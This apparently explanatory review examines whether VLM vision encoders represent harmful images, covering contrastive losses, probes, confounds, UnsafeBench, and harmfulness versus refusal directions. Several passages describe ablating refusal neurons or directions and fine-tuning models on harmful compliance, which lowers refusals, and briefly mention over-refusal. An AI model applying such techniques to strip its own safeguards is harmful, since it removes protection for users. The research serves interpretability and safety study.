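# Whether vision encoders represent harmful visual content, and how training supervision shapes this

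## Vision encoders, language models and harmful images

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. Most VLMs contain a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a set of vectors, and the language model works from those vectors instead of the pixels. Developers train language models extensively to refuse harmful requests in text. Researchers disagree about whether the encoder's vectors separate harmful images from benign ones in a form the language model can use to refuse.

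Suppose a vision-language model (VLM) receives a photograph of a person assembling a weapon, with the request "list the steps". Any reason to refuse has to come from the image, since the same request with a photograph of someone assembling a bookshelf would deserve a full answer. The model has to detect the parts and what the hands are doing with them, connect both with a weapon, and understand the request as asking how to build it. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs on harmful images with one fixed query, which asked for the steps of the pictured activity. Refusal rates ranged from 10.4% to 93.4% across the models. A low rate does not show whether the encoder dropped the relevant detail or the language model received it and answered anyway.

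### From pixels to an answer

The usual encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with patches of 14 × 14 pixels gives a 16 × 16 grid, or 256 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and a stack of layers then updates the vectors. In every layer, each vector takes in information from the others, so a vector that at first represents only the colours and edges of one patch can later carry information about the whole object or scene. The values of these vectors at a given layer are the encoder's activations.

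A projector then maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical projector, a small two-layer network that compresses each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one visual token. Each visual token is a vector of the same size as the language model's word vectors. A grid of 256 patches would yield 64 visual tokens, which are placed beside the text in the input sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the language model in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL attends to visual tokens as it does to any other token while it generates the answer piece by piece.

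Qwen3-VL has a second route from the encoder to the language model, which takes vectors from three levels of the encoder, passes them through separate projectors and adds the results inside the first three layers of the language model. Information from an intermediate encoder layer can therefore reach the language model even if the encoder's last layer has lost it. In a VLM without such a route, the language model receives only what the projector passes on from the encoder layer that feeds it.

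For an image $x$ and a request $q$, with encoder $E$ and projector $P$, the standard design amounts to

$$\text{answer} = \mathrm{LLM}\big(P(E(x)),\, q\big).$$

Only the language model receives the user's request, so the encoder produces the same vectors for a photograph of a weapon whether the user asks for instructions about the weapon or the colour of the table in the picture.

Developers train these parts in stages and often freeze some of them, holding their weights fixed while the others learn. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team began with a caption-trained encoder and a finished language model, froze both, and trained only the projector on about 67 billion tokens. It then trained all three parts together on more than two trillion tokens. The developers of the original Qwen-VL instead trained the encoder in the first two stages and froze it for the final fine-tuning on conversations, according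 to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of VLMs. Researchers who adapt a finished model also tend to freeze the encoder. For example, *Read Before You Use* (2026) fine-tunes only the language model of Qwen3-VL, to preserve the visual representations and save computation.

Freezing the encoder during fine-tuning appears to matter little for general ability. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 68.63% for Qwen3-VL-8B fine-tuned with the encoder frozen throughout, and 68.22% with the encoder trained in two of three stages. The benchmarks cover mathematics and general visual questions, but not safety. If developers freeze the encoder while they teach the model to refuse harmful images, that training cannot create a harm feature in the encoder. It can only change how later parts of the model use the features already there.

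Natively multimodal models are built differently. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, define them as models trained from scratch on all kinds of input at once, without a pre-trained language model or vision encoder. In "early fusion" native models, there is no separate encoder, and a linear map turns image patches into vectors that go straight into the same transformer that handles text. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage in keeping an encoder. Some of the models they call native do have an encoder, trained together with the rest of the model, whereas *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) does not count models that chain an encoder, projector and language model as native. In a model without an encoder, the question is whether the early layers of the single network represent harmful visual content.

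### What the training signal rewards

An encoder keeps the distinctions that help it with its training task. Supervision, the signal that marks an output as right or wrong, therefore affects whether the encoder's vectors represent anything like harm.

The oldest method of training vision encoders uses class labels. Annotators assign each image a name from a fixed list, and the encoder learns to predict that name. The list may include "rifle" but not "threatening a person with a rifle". Training then doesn't directly reward the encoder for distinguishing a threat from a rifle in a shop display, although it may learn the difference as a by-product.

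Language supervision replaces the list with captions from the web. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford and colleagues introduced in 2021. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder side by side on batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. Let $v_i$ be the vector for image $i$ and $u_i$ the vector for its caption, both scaled to length one, so that their product $v_i \cdot u_i$ measures how closely they point the same way. Training raises this similarity for true pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones. Each image has to pick out its own caption among the $N$ in the batch, and each caption its own image:

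$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{v_i\cdot u_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{v_j\cdot u_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss penalises near misses. SigLIP, a later variant by Zhai and colleagues, drops the competition within the batch and treats every combination of image and caption as a separate yes-or-no question:

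$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(a\, v_i\cdot u_j + b)\big)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is $+1$ for a true pair and $-1$ otherwise, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the model learns $a$ and $b$. Neither formula contains a term for safety. The encoder learns about harm to the extent that captions mention it. Training on a caption with the word "execution" or "riot" rewards the encoder for keeping the features that distinguish such scenes, but training on a caption that doesn't mention the violence in a picture does not.

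Caption-trained encoders have become the common choice for VLMs, and a comparison in *PaLI-3 Vision Language Models* (2023) helps to explain why. The paper tests a label-trained encoder and a caption-trained one, SigLIP, in the same VLM. Linear classifiers performed better on the label-trained encoder's outputs on many tasks, but the VLM performed better with SigLIP, by a large margin on the most detailed image-understanding tasks. Linear classifier performance is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a language model can use an encoder's outputs.

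Self-supervised training uses only images. In the DINO models, a "student" network receives one cropped or altered view of an image and learns to match the output of a "teacher" network on another view of the same image. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's past weights. This task favors features that stay constant across views, such as shapes, parts and textures. Training includes no text to indicate that two similar-looking scenes differ in meaning or that two different-looking scenes are both violent.

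Safety labels mark content as safe or unsafe, sometimes with the type and degree of risk. Liu, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models*, kept a CLIP encoder frozen and trained added modules to predict the type and level of risk from its output. Other work uses safety labels to change the encoder itself. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) aims to remove unsafe concepts from CLIP by training on quadruplets of a safe image, an unsafe image and a sentence for each. According to *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), this approach disturbs what the encoder learned before, because it ties each unsafe input to a single fixed safe caption. Moving the vectors of unsafe images towards those of safe ones may also make it harder for a risk classifier to tell them apart.

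Refusal examples show the model an image, a request and the response its developers want, often alongside a worse response. The training signal applies to the words of the answer. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *ContraSafe-VL* that such data teach a model how to respond but little about how to use the image to judge safety. If most dangerous examples also contain dangerously worded requests, a model can learn to give the desired responses by attending to that wording.

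### Why "harmful" is not a category like "dog"

Whether an image is harmful depends on the policy in force as well as on what the image shows. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes acceptability as a relation between an image and the current policy, and tests image filters on the same picture under policies that permit it and policies that block it. Many filters that scored respectably on ordinary safe/unsafe classification did very badly when they had to get both verdicts right. Policy changes are routine in deployment, and *SingGuard* (2026) notes that policies vary between products, regions and stages of release. Liu and colleagues point out that a service may describe lawful explicit content to adults in some countries but must withhold it from minors. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) gives an example of a policy that allows sexual content permitting one image but still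 blocking the others shown beside it.

People also disagree about which images are harmful. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 raters from 30 demographic groups to judge 1,000 generated images together with their prompts. Agreement between raters was 0.24, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When raters scored how harmful they personally found an image, the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, and the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The agreement figure overstates how much people disagree about images in general, because the study deliberately used borderline images on which earlier raters had split. In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) warn that tests which don't separate borderline from clearly unsafe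 content lead to both needless blocking and missed harm.

Some harm arises only when an image is combined with text. A photograph of a bottle of bleach next to a bottle of ammonia is ordinary, and so is the question "can I mix these for a stronger cleaner?", but answering "yes" could poison someone. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes such pairings, in which each part is safe alone, from those in which the image itself is harmful. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) treats detecting them as a problem of reasoning across image and text.

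A standard encoder cannot represent harm of this kind, regardless of its size or training data, because its output depends only on the image. Suppose the image $x$ is harmful with request $q_1$ and harmless with request $q_2$. The encoder outputs $E(x)$ in both cases, so no classifier given only $E(x)$ can tell them apart. The same holds for one image under two policies. The encoder can supply information needed for the judgement, here that the bottles hold bleach and ammonia, but a downstream component has to combine it with the request.

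Harmful visual content is anything an image shows that a stated policy or a group of raters counts as harmful, such as violence, sexual abuse or hate symbols. Any result about an encoder and harm is therefore a result about a particular set of labels. Images of text need separate treatment because the harm is in the words, which a model has to read. *Transfer Safety Awareness* classifies FigStep, a benchmark that writes harmful instructions into images, under unsafe images.

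### Recognition, judgement and refusal

In the weapon case, recognition means that the model's internal state represents what the picture shows, which is hands fitting a barrel and a trigger assembly together. Judgement means that the model combines this information with the request and a policy, and concludes that the steps would be instructions for building a weapon. Refusal means that the model declines the request because of that conclusion.

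A model's refusal rate is poor evidence of how well its vision encoder represents harmful content, whether the rate is high or low. In *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), language models that take video usually described harmful videos correctly, but refused far less often when the accompanying question sounded innocent than when it was openly harmful. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) finds that VLMs under a safety instruction can decline to answer even though the information needed for the answer remains available inside them. A model may therefore comply despite good visual information, or refuse because of the wording. It may also refuse a request it should have answered, which researchers call over-refusal.

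### Decodable, dedicated and used

The statement that a model "represents harm" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for another.

Harm is decodable from activations when a simple classifier, typically a linear one, can tell harmful from benign images from those activations alone. Decodability is the weakest claim about whether an encoder represents harm. Li and colleagues caution that a classifier trained on content labels may learn to detect weapons instead of anything about safety. If every harmful image in a dataset contains a gun or blood, a classifier that adds up evidence for guns and blood will score well, even if the encoder represents nothing more general than those two features.

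A dedicated feature is a unit, a direction or a small subspace of the activations that responds to harm across image sources and kinds of harm. It would respond to the weapon on the workbench, a hate symbol and a scene of abuse, in both photographs and drawings, but not to a kitchen knife on a chopping board. A dedicated feature makes harm decodable, but harm can also be decodable without one, so failing to find one does not show that the model doesn't represent harm. Li and colleagues call the visual safety signal in their models "diffuse", by which they mean spread over many components, not absent.

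A feature counts as used if altering it changes refusal selectively, without damaging the model in general, so identifying one requires an intervention. Li and colleagues first searched language models for neurons whose activity on text correlated with refusal, and found 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model. They then replaced the activity of the strongest candidates, one neuron at a time, with its average on safe requests, and checked whether the model's tendency to refuse fell. After up to three rounds of searching and testing, 48 to 130 neurons per model passed.

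The condition about general damage is just as important. When Li and colleagues removed 500 directions from the activations of Qwen2.5-VL on text, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 1,083%. Refusals fell by 27 percentage points because the model no longer worked.

A feature that a model uses to refuse images is not necessarily dedicated to harm. For example, the model could refuse because of a feature for guns and have no feature for harm in general. A working refusal mechanism in the language model also does not show that the model uses a given feature in the encoder. Li and colleagues intervened only in the language model and did not examine the encoder or the projector.

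## Tests for whether a model represents harm

To test whether a model represents harm, researchers first run it on images labelled harmful or safe and record the activations at one layer. A vision encoder produces a vector for every image patch, so they usually get a single vector $h$ per image by averaging the patch vectors or using a summary vector that some encoders compute. Analysing these activations can show that harm is decodable from them. To show that the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the activations while the model runs and see whether its answers change.

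### Reading harm from activations

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a frozen model's activations. For harm, it usually takes the form of a logistic regression:

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training sets the probe's weights $w$ and offset $b$ and leaves the model unchanged. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on images that were not used in training. High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the activations separates the two groups of images in that dataset.

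Low accuracy from a linear probe is weak evidence that the information is missing. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether language models have already seen benchmark questions, notes that a negative result shows only that a property is not linearly decodable from the activations tested. The information may be in another layer, in a few patch vectors whose signal is lost in averaging, or in a nonlinear form. A more powerful probe can succeed even when the encoder does little to represent the property, because it can recover anything computable from the input. A large enough network could detect violence from raw pixels, so its success on an encoder's activations would reveal little about the encoder.

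A simpler method is to subtract the average activation of safe images from that of harmful images:

$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \hat d = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The result is a harmfulness direction, and $h \cdot \hat d$ measures how far an image lies along it. Suppose activations have two dimensions, safe images average $(1, 2)$ and harmful images average $(4, 6)$. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat d = (0.6, 0.8)$. A new image with activations $(3, 5)$ has a component of $3 \times 0.6 + 5 \times 0.8 = 5.8$ along this direction, compared with 2.2 for the safe average and 7.2 for the harmful average. If the threshold is halfway between the two averages, at 4.7, the classifier labels the new image harmful.

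The direction $\hat d$ includes every average difference between the two groups, including those unrelated to harm. If the harmful images are also darker, $\hat d$ partly measures darkness.

Angular separation compares pairs of images instead of averages. Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, sample pairs of two safe images, pairs of two unsafe images and mixed pairs. For each pair they compute the angle between the activation vectors:

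$$\theta(a,b) = \arccos \frac{h_a \cdot h_b}{\lVert h_a \rVert\,\lVert h_b \rVert}$$

They then subtract the average angle within each class from the average angle across classes:

$$\Delta_{SS} = \mathbb{E}[\theta(S,U)] - \mathbb{E}[\theta(S,S)], \qquad \Delta_{UU} = \mathbb{E}[\theta(S,U)] - \mathbb{E}[\theta(U,U)]$$

A layer separates the classes by this measure if and only if both values are positive. For example, if the average angle is 60° for mixed pairs, 50° for safe pairs and 63° for unsafe pairs, then $\Delta_{SS}$ is 10° but $\Delta_{UU}$ is −3°, so the layer does not separate them. This can happen when the unsafe images are more varied than the safe ones.

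Angular separation does not independently confirm a difference in class means. If all vectors are scaled to length one and cosine similarity replaces the angle, the two gaps (within-class similarity minus cross-class similarity) add up to exactly $\lVert m_S - m_U \rVert^2$, where $m_S$ and $m_U$ are the averages of the scaled vectors in each class. The angular test mainly adds information about how spread out each class is. It also ignores vector length. In the two-dimensional example, the class averages are 5 units apart, but the angle between them is only about 7°.

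### Changing the activations

The most common intervention removes the component along a direction by projecting it out:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

In the example, this turns $(3, 5)$ into $(-0.48, 0.36)$, which has no component along $\hat d$. To remove a subspace, researchers subtract the components along $k$ perpendicular directions of length one:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (h \cdot v_i)\, v_i$$

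Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that removing the direction a probe finds usually leaves the information in the model, so whether refusals fall afterwards doesn't show whether the model needed that information. Jiang trained small sequence models on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, projected out the direction a probe had found, and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe matched the old one's accuracy in every case Jiang checked. In one model accuracy was 1.000 before and after, and in another it went from 0.987 to 0.988.

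In a small example from the paper, a model stores the same yes-or-no value $y$ in two coordinates, so that $h = (y, y)$, and a probe reads the first. Projecting out the first coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ from the second. The model's performance collapses if the rest of the model relies on the first coordinate, even though the information is still there, but doesn't change if the rest relies on the second. Similarly, a VLM might keep refusing after one harmfulness direction is removed because other directions carry the same signal.

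Jiang's remedy is to remove one probe direction after another until no linear probe does better than chance, then measure the drop in accuracy. Removing this larger subspace reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. Some of these representations had looked irrelevant when Jiang removed only one direction. The procedure does not remove information that a linear probe cannot detect.

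Steering changes the strength of a component instead of removing it. Karamat and colleagues use

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d.$$

Multiplying both sides by $\hat d$, and using $\hat d \cdot \hat d = 1$, gives

$$h' \cdot \hat d = (1 + \alpha)\,(h \cdot \hat d).$$

The intervention therefore multiplies the component by $1 + \alpha$ and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. For the image at $(3, 5)$:

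| $\alpha$ | Component multiplied by | New component | New activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11.6 | (6.48, 9.64) |
| 0 | 1 | 5.8 | (3, 5) |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | (−0.48, 0.36) |
| −2 | −1 | −5.8 | (−3.96, −4.28) |

Setting $\alpha = -1$ makes the component zero, which is not necessarily neutral. The average safe image in the example has a component of 2.2, so $\alpha = -1$ moves the image past the safe average, and $\alpha = -2$ may move it to a region where no real image lies. If the model then behaves oddly, the cause may be that its activations are unlike any that occurred in training. This problem could affect the experiments on Qwen3-VL's encoder, in which Karamat and colleagues set $\alpha$ as high as 4 and as low as −4, multiplying the component by 5 and −3.

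A positive $\alpha$ also doesn't always make the model represent an image as more harmful. If an image's component is already negative, $\alpha = 1$ doubles it, making it more negative. To shift all inputs in the same direction, researchers add the same vector to each. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this in text-only models by adding the difference of class means itself, $h' = h + d$.

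Replacing an activation with its average over safe inputs, as Li and colleagues did with single neurons, avoids the problem with zero. If neuron $n$ has activations $a_n(s_1), \dots, a_n(s_N)$ on $N$ safe requests, its average is

$$\bar a_n = \frac{a_n(s_1) + \dots + a_n(s_N)}{N},$$

and the researchers hold the neuron at that value while the model processes a harmful request. This approximates what the neuron would have done if the request had been safe. The same idea applied to the two-dimensional example would set the component to 2.2 instead of 0 and give $(0.84, 2.12)$.

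To measure the effect, Li and colleagues add up the probabilities the model gives to the opening tokens of 17 standard refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", and average the drop in this total over 250 harmful requests. Changing almost any neuron shifts the total slightly, so they repeat the procedure on 300 control neurons that the initial search had not selected. The score for a candidate neuron is

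$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

where $\overline{\Delta P}_n$ is its average effect, and $\mu_{\text{control}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{control}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the effects of the control neurons. If control neurons lowered the total by 0.1 points on average with a standard deviation of 0.2, a candidate that lowered it by 1.1 points would score 5. Because the measure depends on how an answer begins, a high score can also belong to a neuron that affects the wording of refusals more than the decision to refuse.

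### Sparse autoencoder features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. An encoding step computes the features, and a decoding step reconstructs the original activations from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

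Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few features. Researchers can then look at the images that activate each feature most strongly. A feature that responds to many kinds of harm might be a dedicated harm feature. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by subtracting its contribution from $h$ and checking whether refusals change.

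Features that look interpretable can still mislead. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers to detect malicious text prompts from the activations of language models, using 18 datasets. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential sparse autoencoder features were useful only because particular datasets were in the training set. One such feature might detect the formatting of emails, which helps if a whole dataset of harmless prompts consists of emails. On datasets held out of training, a probe on sparse autoencoder features also performed worse than a probe on the raw activations, with an AUC of 0.838 against 0.912. (AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one.)

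### When a probe recognises the collection

Most tests of harm representations need many harmful and many safe images, and it is convenient to take the two sets from different sources. A probe can then classify the images correctly by detecting their source.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher takes 1,000 harmful images from a web forum and 1,000 safe ones from a library of professional photographs. Of the forum images, 97% have visible compression marks, compared with 3% of the library images. A probe that detects only compression marks gets 970 images right in each group, so its accuracy is 97%. The researcher then tests it on 500 harmful and 500 safe images that all come from the forum. The probe labels 97% of each group harmful, so it gets 485 of the harmful images and 15 of the safe ones right, an accuracy of 50%, which is the same as guessing.

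Real encoders pick up this kind of information. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained networks to identify which of three large image datasets a picture came from. All three are broad collections from the internet, yet a standard network classified 84.7% of unseen images correctly, compared with 33.3% by guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Liu and He also trained a self-supervised model on the combined images without dataset labels, then froze it and trained a linear classifier on its features. The classifier identified the correct dataset 78% of the time. It is a linear probe, so a harm probe on similar features could use the same signal.

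Text-only experiments show how much testing a probe on prompts from its training datasets can inflate results. Fomin's probe had an AUC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a larger drop. Their probes detected malicious prompts with more than 98% accuracy on familiar datasets, but recognised between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar malicious datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the familiar datasets.

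Wang and colleagues then changed the meaning of the malicious prompts while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts. When they rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had learned the typical phrasing of malicious prompts along with, or instead of, their meaning. Image collections may also have their own regularities, such as watermarks, camera angles or the look of a particular image generator.

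### Controls

The edited prompts are a text version of matched pairs, which differ in harm and as little else as possible. An image pair might show the same person in the same room, holding a knife to someone's throat in one image and holding a phone in the other. The ViSU dataset, made for training Safe-CLIP, contains pairs of safe and unsafe images. Matching controls only for what the two images share, so if one is a photograph and the other is generated, a probe can still separate them by how they were made.

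Hard safe images, such as a surgical wound, a film prop or a museum display of Nazi uniforms, resemble harmful ones but don't break the policy. A probe that has learned to detect blood, guns or swastikas will wrongly flag many of them. Easy safe images, such as landscapes and pets, do not reveal this weakness.

Holding out a source means training on some collections and testing on another, as Fomin did. This addresses the source confound directly, provided that the new collection contains both harmful and safe images. Holding out a category means, for example, training on violence and sexual content and testing on hate symbols. Success would be evidence of something more general than a separate detector for each kind of harm, which is necessary for a dedicated harm feature. The categories must not share obvious cues, since a detector trained on violence could also work on self-harm just by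 detecting blood.

Shuffled labels show what a probe can learn when there is no real relationship to find. A linear probe with more dimensions than training images can usually fit any labelling perfectly, so its accuracy on the training images means nothing. Hewitt and Liang introduced a more demanding version for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word type a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so that a probe could learn the labels but only by memorising them word by word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure:

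$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

An equivalent for images would assign random labels to kinds of object, for example labelling dogs and ladders positive and cats and cups negative. If a probe learned these labels almost as well as it learned harm, it might have learned harm as a list of objects too.

Shuffling labels does not reveal the source confound. In the invented example, randomly shuffled labels would no longer match the collections, so the compression probe's accuracy would fall from 97% to about 50%. Its selectivity would be a reassuring 47 points, even though it detects compression rather than harm. *Excess Separability* therefore also requires a comparison with the best classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets. For images, this classifier could receive only colour statistics,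 sharpness and file properties. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) suggests a more systematic approach. It transforms images to keep only one type of information, for instance into depth maps that preserve spatial layout but not texture, and trains a new network to identify the dataset. Comparing the network's accuracy with the 82.0% achieved on the original images shows how much that type of information helps identify the dataset.

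Random directions are the equivalent control for interventions. When Li and colleagues removed the 50 directions that best separated harmful from safe images in one layer of Qwen2.5-VL's language model, refusals fell by 53 percentage points. Removing 50 random directions lowered refusals by 25 points, so only the remaining 28 points are evidence about harm. A random direction is a fair comparison only if activations vary along it about as much as along the tested direction, because removing a direction with almost no variation barely changes the activations. Jiang therefore also tested random directions matched for variance.

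These controls are needed for some of the best-known VLM safety datasets. Li and colleagues' VISAFE-DETECT, for example, takes its harmful images from safety datasets and its safe images from general ones such as COCO and ImageNet, so any probe trained on it could be detecting an image's source rather than harm.

### UnsafeBench

*UnsafeBench* is better suited to such tests because its safe and unsafe images come from the same searches. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) started from 11 categories in OpenAI's content policy for its DALL·E image generator: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, political content, health and spam. They turned these into 158 keywords and searched LAION-5B, a collection of web images, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images.

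Two of the authors independently labelled each of the 12,932 images as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge. A third labelled the images on which they disagreed, and the majority label was final. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.47, which the authors describe as moderate. They excluded the images labelled impossible to judge, leaving 10,146.

| Collection | Safe | Unsafe | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
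| LAION-5B (web images) | 3,228 | 1,832 | 755 |
| Lexica (AI-generated) | 2,870 | 2,216 | 2,031 |
| Total | 6,098 | 4,048 | 2,786 |

Most images in each collection are safe, so a probe that used only an image's source collection could reach at most 60% accuracy, by labeling every image "safe". The safe images are also hard to distinguish from harmful ones, because a search for something harmful returned them. Karamat and colleagues use them for this reason, alongside "clean" safe images from a general caption dataset.

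Some confounds remain. One keyword may return mostly unsafe images and another mostly safe ones, so a probe could learn the search topics rather than harm. The label "unsafe" also covers things as different as gore and spam, so there may be no single visual property for a probe to find. The labels reflect three researchers' reading of one company's policy.

UnsafeBench has separate collections of web images and generated images, so researchers can train a classifier on one type and test it on the other. Qu and colleagues tested two existing classifiers that are effectively linear probes on CLIP. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed unsafe images and false alarms. On sexual content, the classifier trained on real images scored 0.783 on web images and 0.678 on generated ones. The classifier trained on generated images scored 0.692 on web images and 0.815 on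 generated ones. Each did better on the type it was trained on, so the gap cannot be due to one collection being harder. Both still detected much of the sexual content in the unfamiliar collection, so they had learned more than the style of their training images.

Qu and colleagues also redrew real unsafe images in the style of oil paintings and rearranged them into grids. They removed versions in which the content had changed, then tested three classifiers, all trained on real images, on the rest. Accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger and the grids became larger.

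### Labels for content and labels for behaviour

The harmfulness direction also depends on what the labels describe. Content labels record whether an input is harmful, and behaviour labels record whether the model refused it. The two sets of labels differ when a model answers harmful requests or refuses safe ones, and the directions computed from them can then differ too.

Li and colleagues labelled inputs by the model's behaviour so that their probe would not simply detect weapons, but they kept only harmful inputs that the model refused and safe inputs that it answered. Behaviour labels and content labels agree on all of those examples, so a weapon detector could still separate them. They test the link with refusal only later, when they change the neurons' activations.

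Zhao and colleagues studied cases where the labels differ, using three text-only language models. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the full prompt, which ends with a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. Activations at the last instruction token clustered by harmfulness. Those for harmful instructions that the model answered were closer to those for other harmful instructions than to those for safe ones. Activations at the last token of the full prompt clustered by whether the model refused.

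The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between them was about 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. We cannot conclude from this low similarity alone that the model separates the two concepts, because the directions come from different positions as well as different labels. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to as much as 94%, and the refusal direction to 100%.

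To separate recognising harm from refusing, Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the two lead to opposite answers. After each instruction, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model normally answers "No" for a harmless instruction. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", as expected if the model now treats the instruction as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which resembles a refusal. These different effects are stronger evidence that the two directions are distinct than their low cosine similarity is.

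The researchers also fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of answering harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their activations at the end of the instruction still placed those requests among the harmful ones. *HARC* (2026) likewise finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in certain layers and reports the same structure in five families of text models.

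All of these experiments used text, so they do not establish that VLMs represent harmful images and refusals separately. The positions that Zhao and colleagues compared exist only in the language model. A standard vision encoder does not decide whether to refuse, so it has no refusal direction in the same sense. If researchers label images by whether the VLM refused and look for a direction in the encoder, the direction they find will reflect whatever visual properties tend to precede a refusal. Those might include harmful content, but also legible text or a resemblance to images from the model's safety training.

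## What pre-training teaches an encoder about harmful images

An encoder can learn to separate harmful images from benign ones even if nobody ever labels an image as harmful. Web captions name weapons, injuries and slurs, and contrastive training rewards any visual feature that helps to match an image with its caption. The gradient of the loss shows how this works. Take an image with vector $v$ and its caption $u_1$, and let $p_j$ be the probability that the model currently gives to caption $j$ in the batch. Leaving aside the scaling of $v$ to length one, the image-to-caption half of the loss moves $v$ in the direction

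$$u_1 - \sum_j p_j\,u_j.$$

Suppose the batch contains two captions, "a man holding a rifle" and "a man holding a broom", and the model gives the first, correct caption a probability of 0.6. The direction is then $u_1 - 0.6\,u_1 - 0.4\,u_2 = 0.4\,(u_1 - u_2)$, so the step moves the image vector in the direction that separates the rifle caption from the broom caption in the text encoder. If the second caption were "a bowl of soup", the encoder could find the right match just by detecting a person. The correct caption would have a probability near 1, the step would be close to zero, and the encoder would learn almost nothing about the rifle. How much it learns about weapons therefore depends on how often a batch contains captions that differ mainly in the weapon.

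Few captions call a picture harmful, but features for rifles, wounds and swastikas can be enough to make harm decodable.

Class labels reward some of the same features, since ImageNet, the standard labelled collection, has classes such as "revolver" and "guillotine". However, each image has only one label, which may not record the violence it shows. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, found an ImageNet picture of a bloodstained bathtub labelled only "tub", and one of a person murdered with a screwdriver labelled only "screwdriver".

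In image-only training, by contrast, two crops of the murder scene may both show blood, and a feature for blood then helps the student network match the teacher. The encoder may therefore keep much of the visual detail of violence.

### Q16 and the moral ratings of photographs

Schramowski and colleagues ran an early and still useful test of whether captions affect what an encoder learns about harmful images. Their classifier, Q16, is named after a question in a proposed form for documenting datasets, which asks whether any of the data might be offensive, threatening or otherwise distressing.

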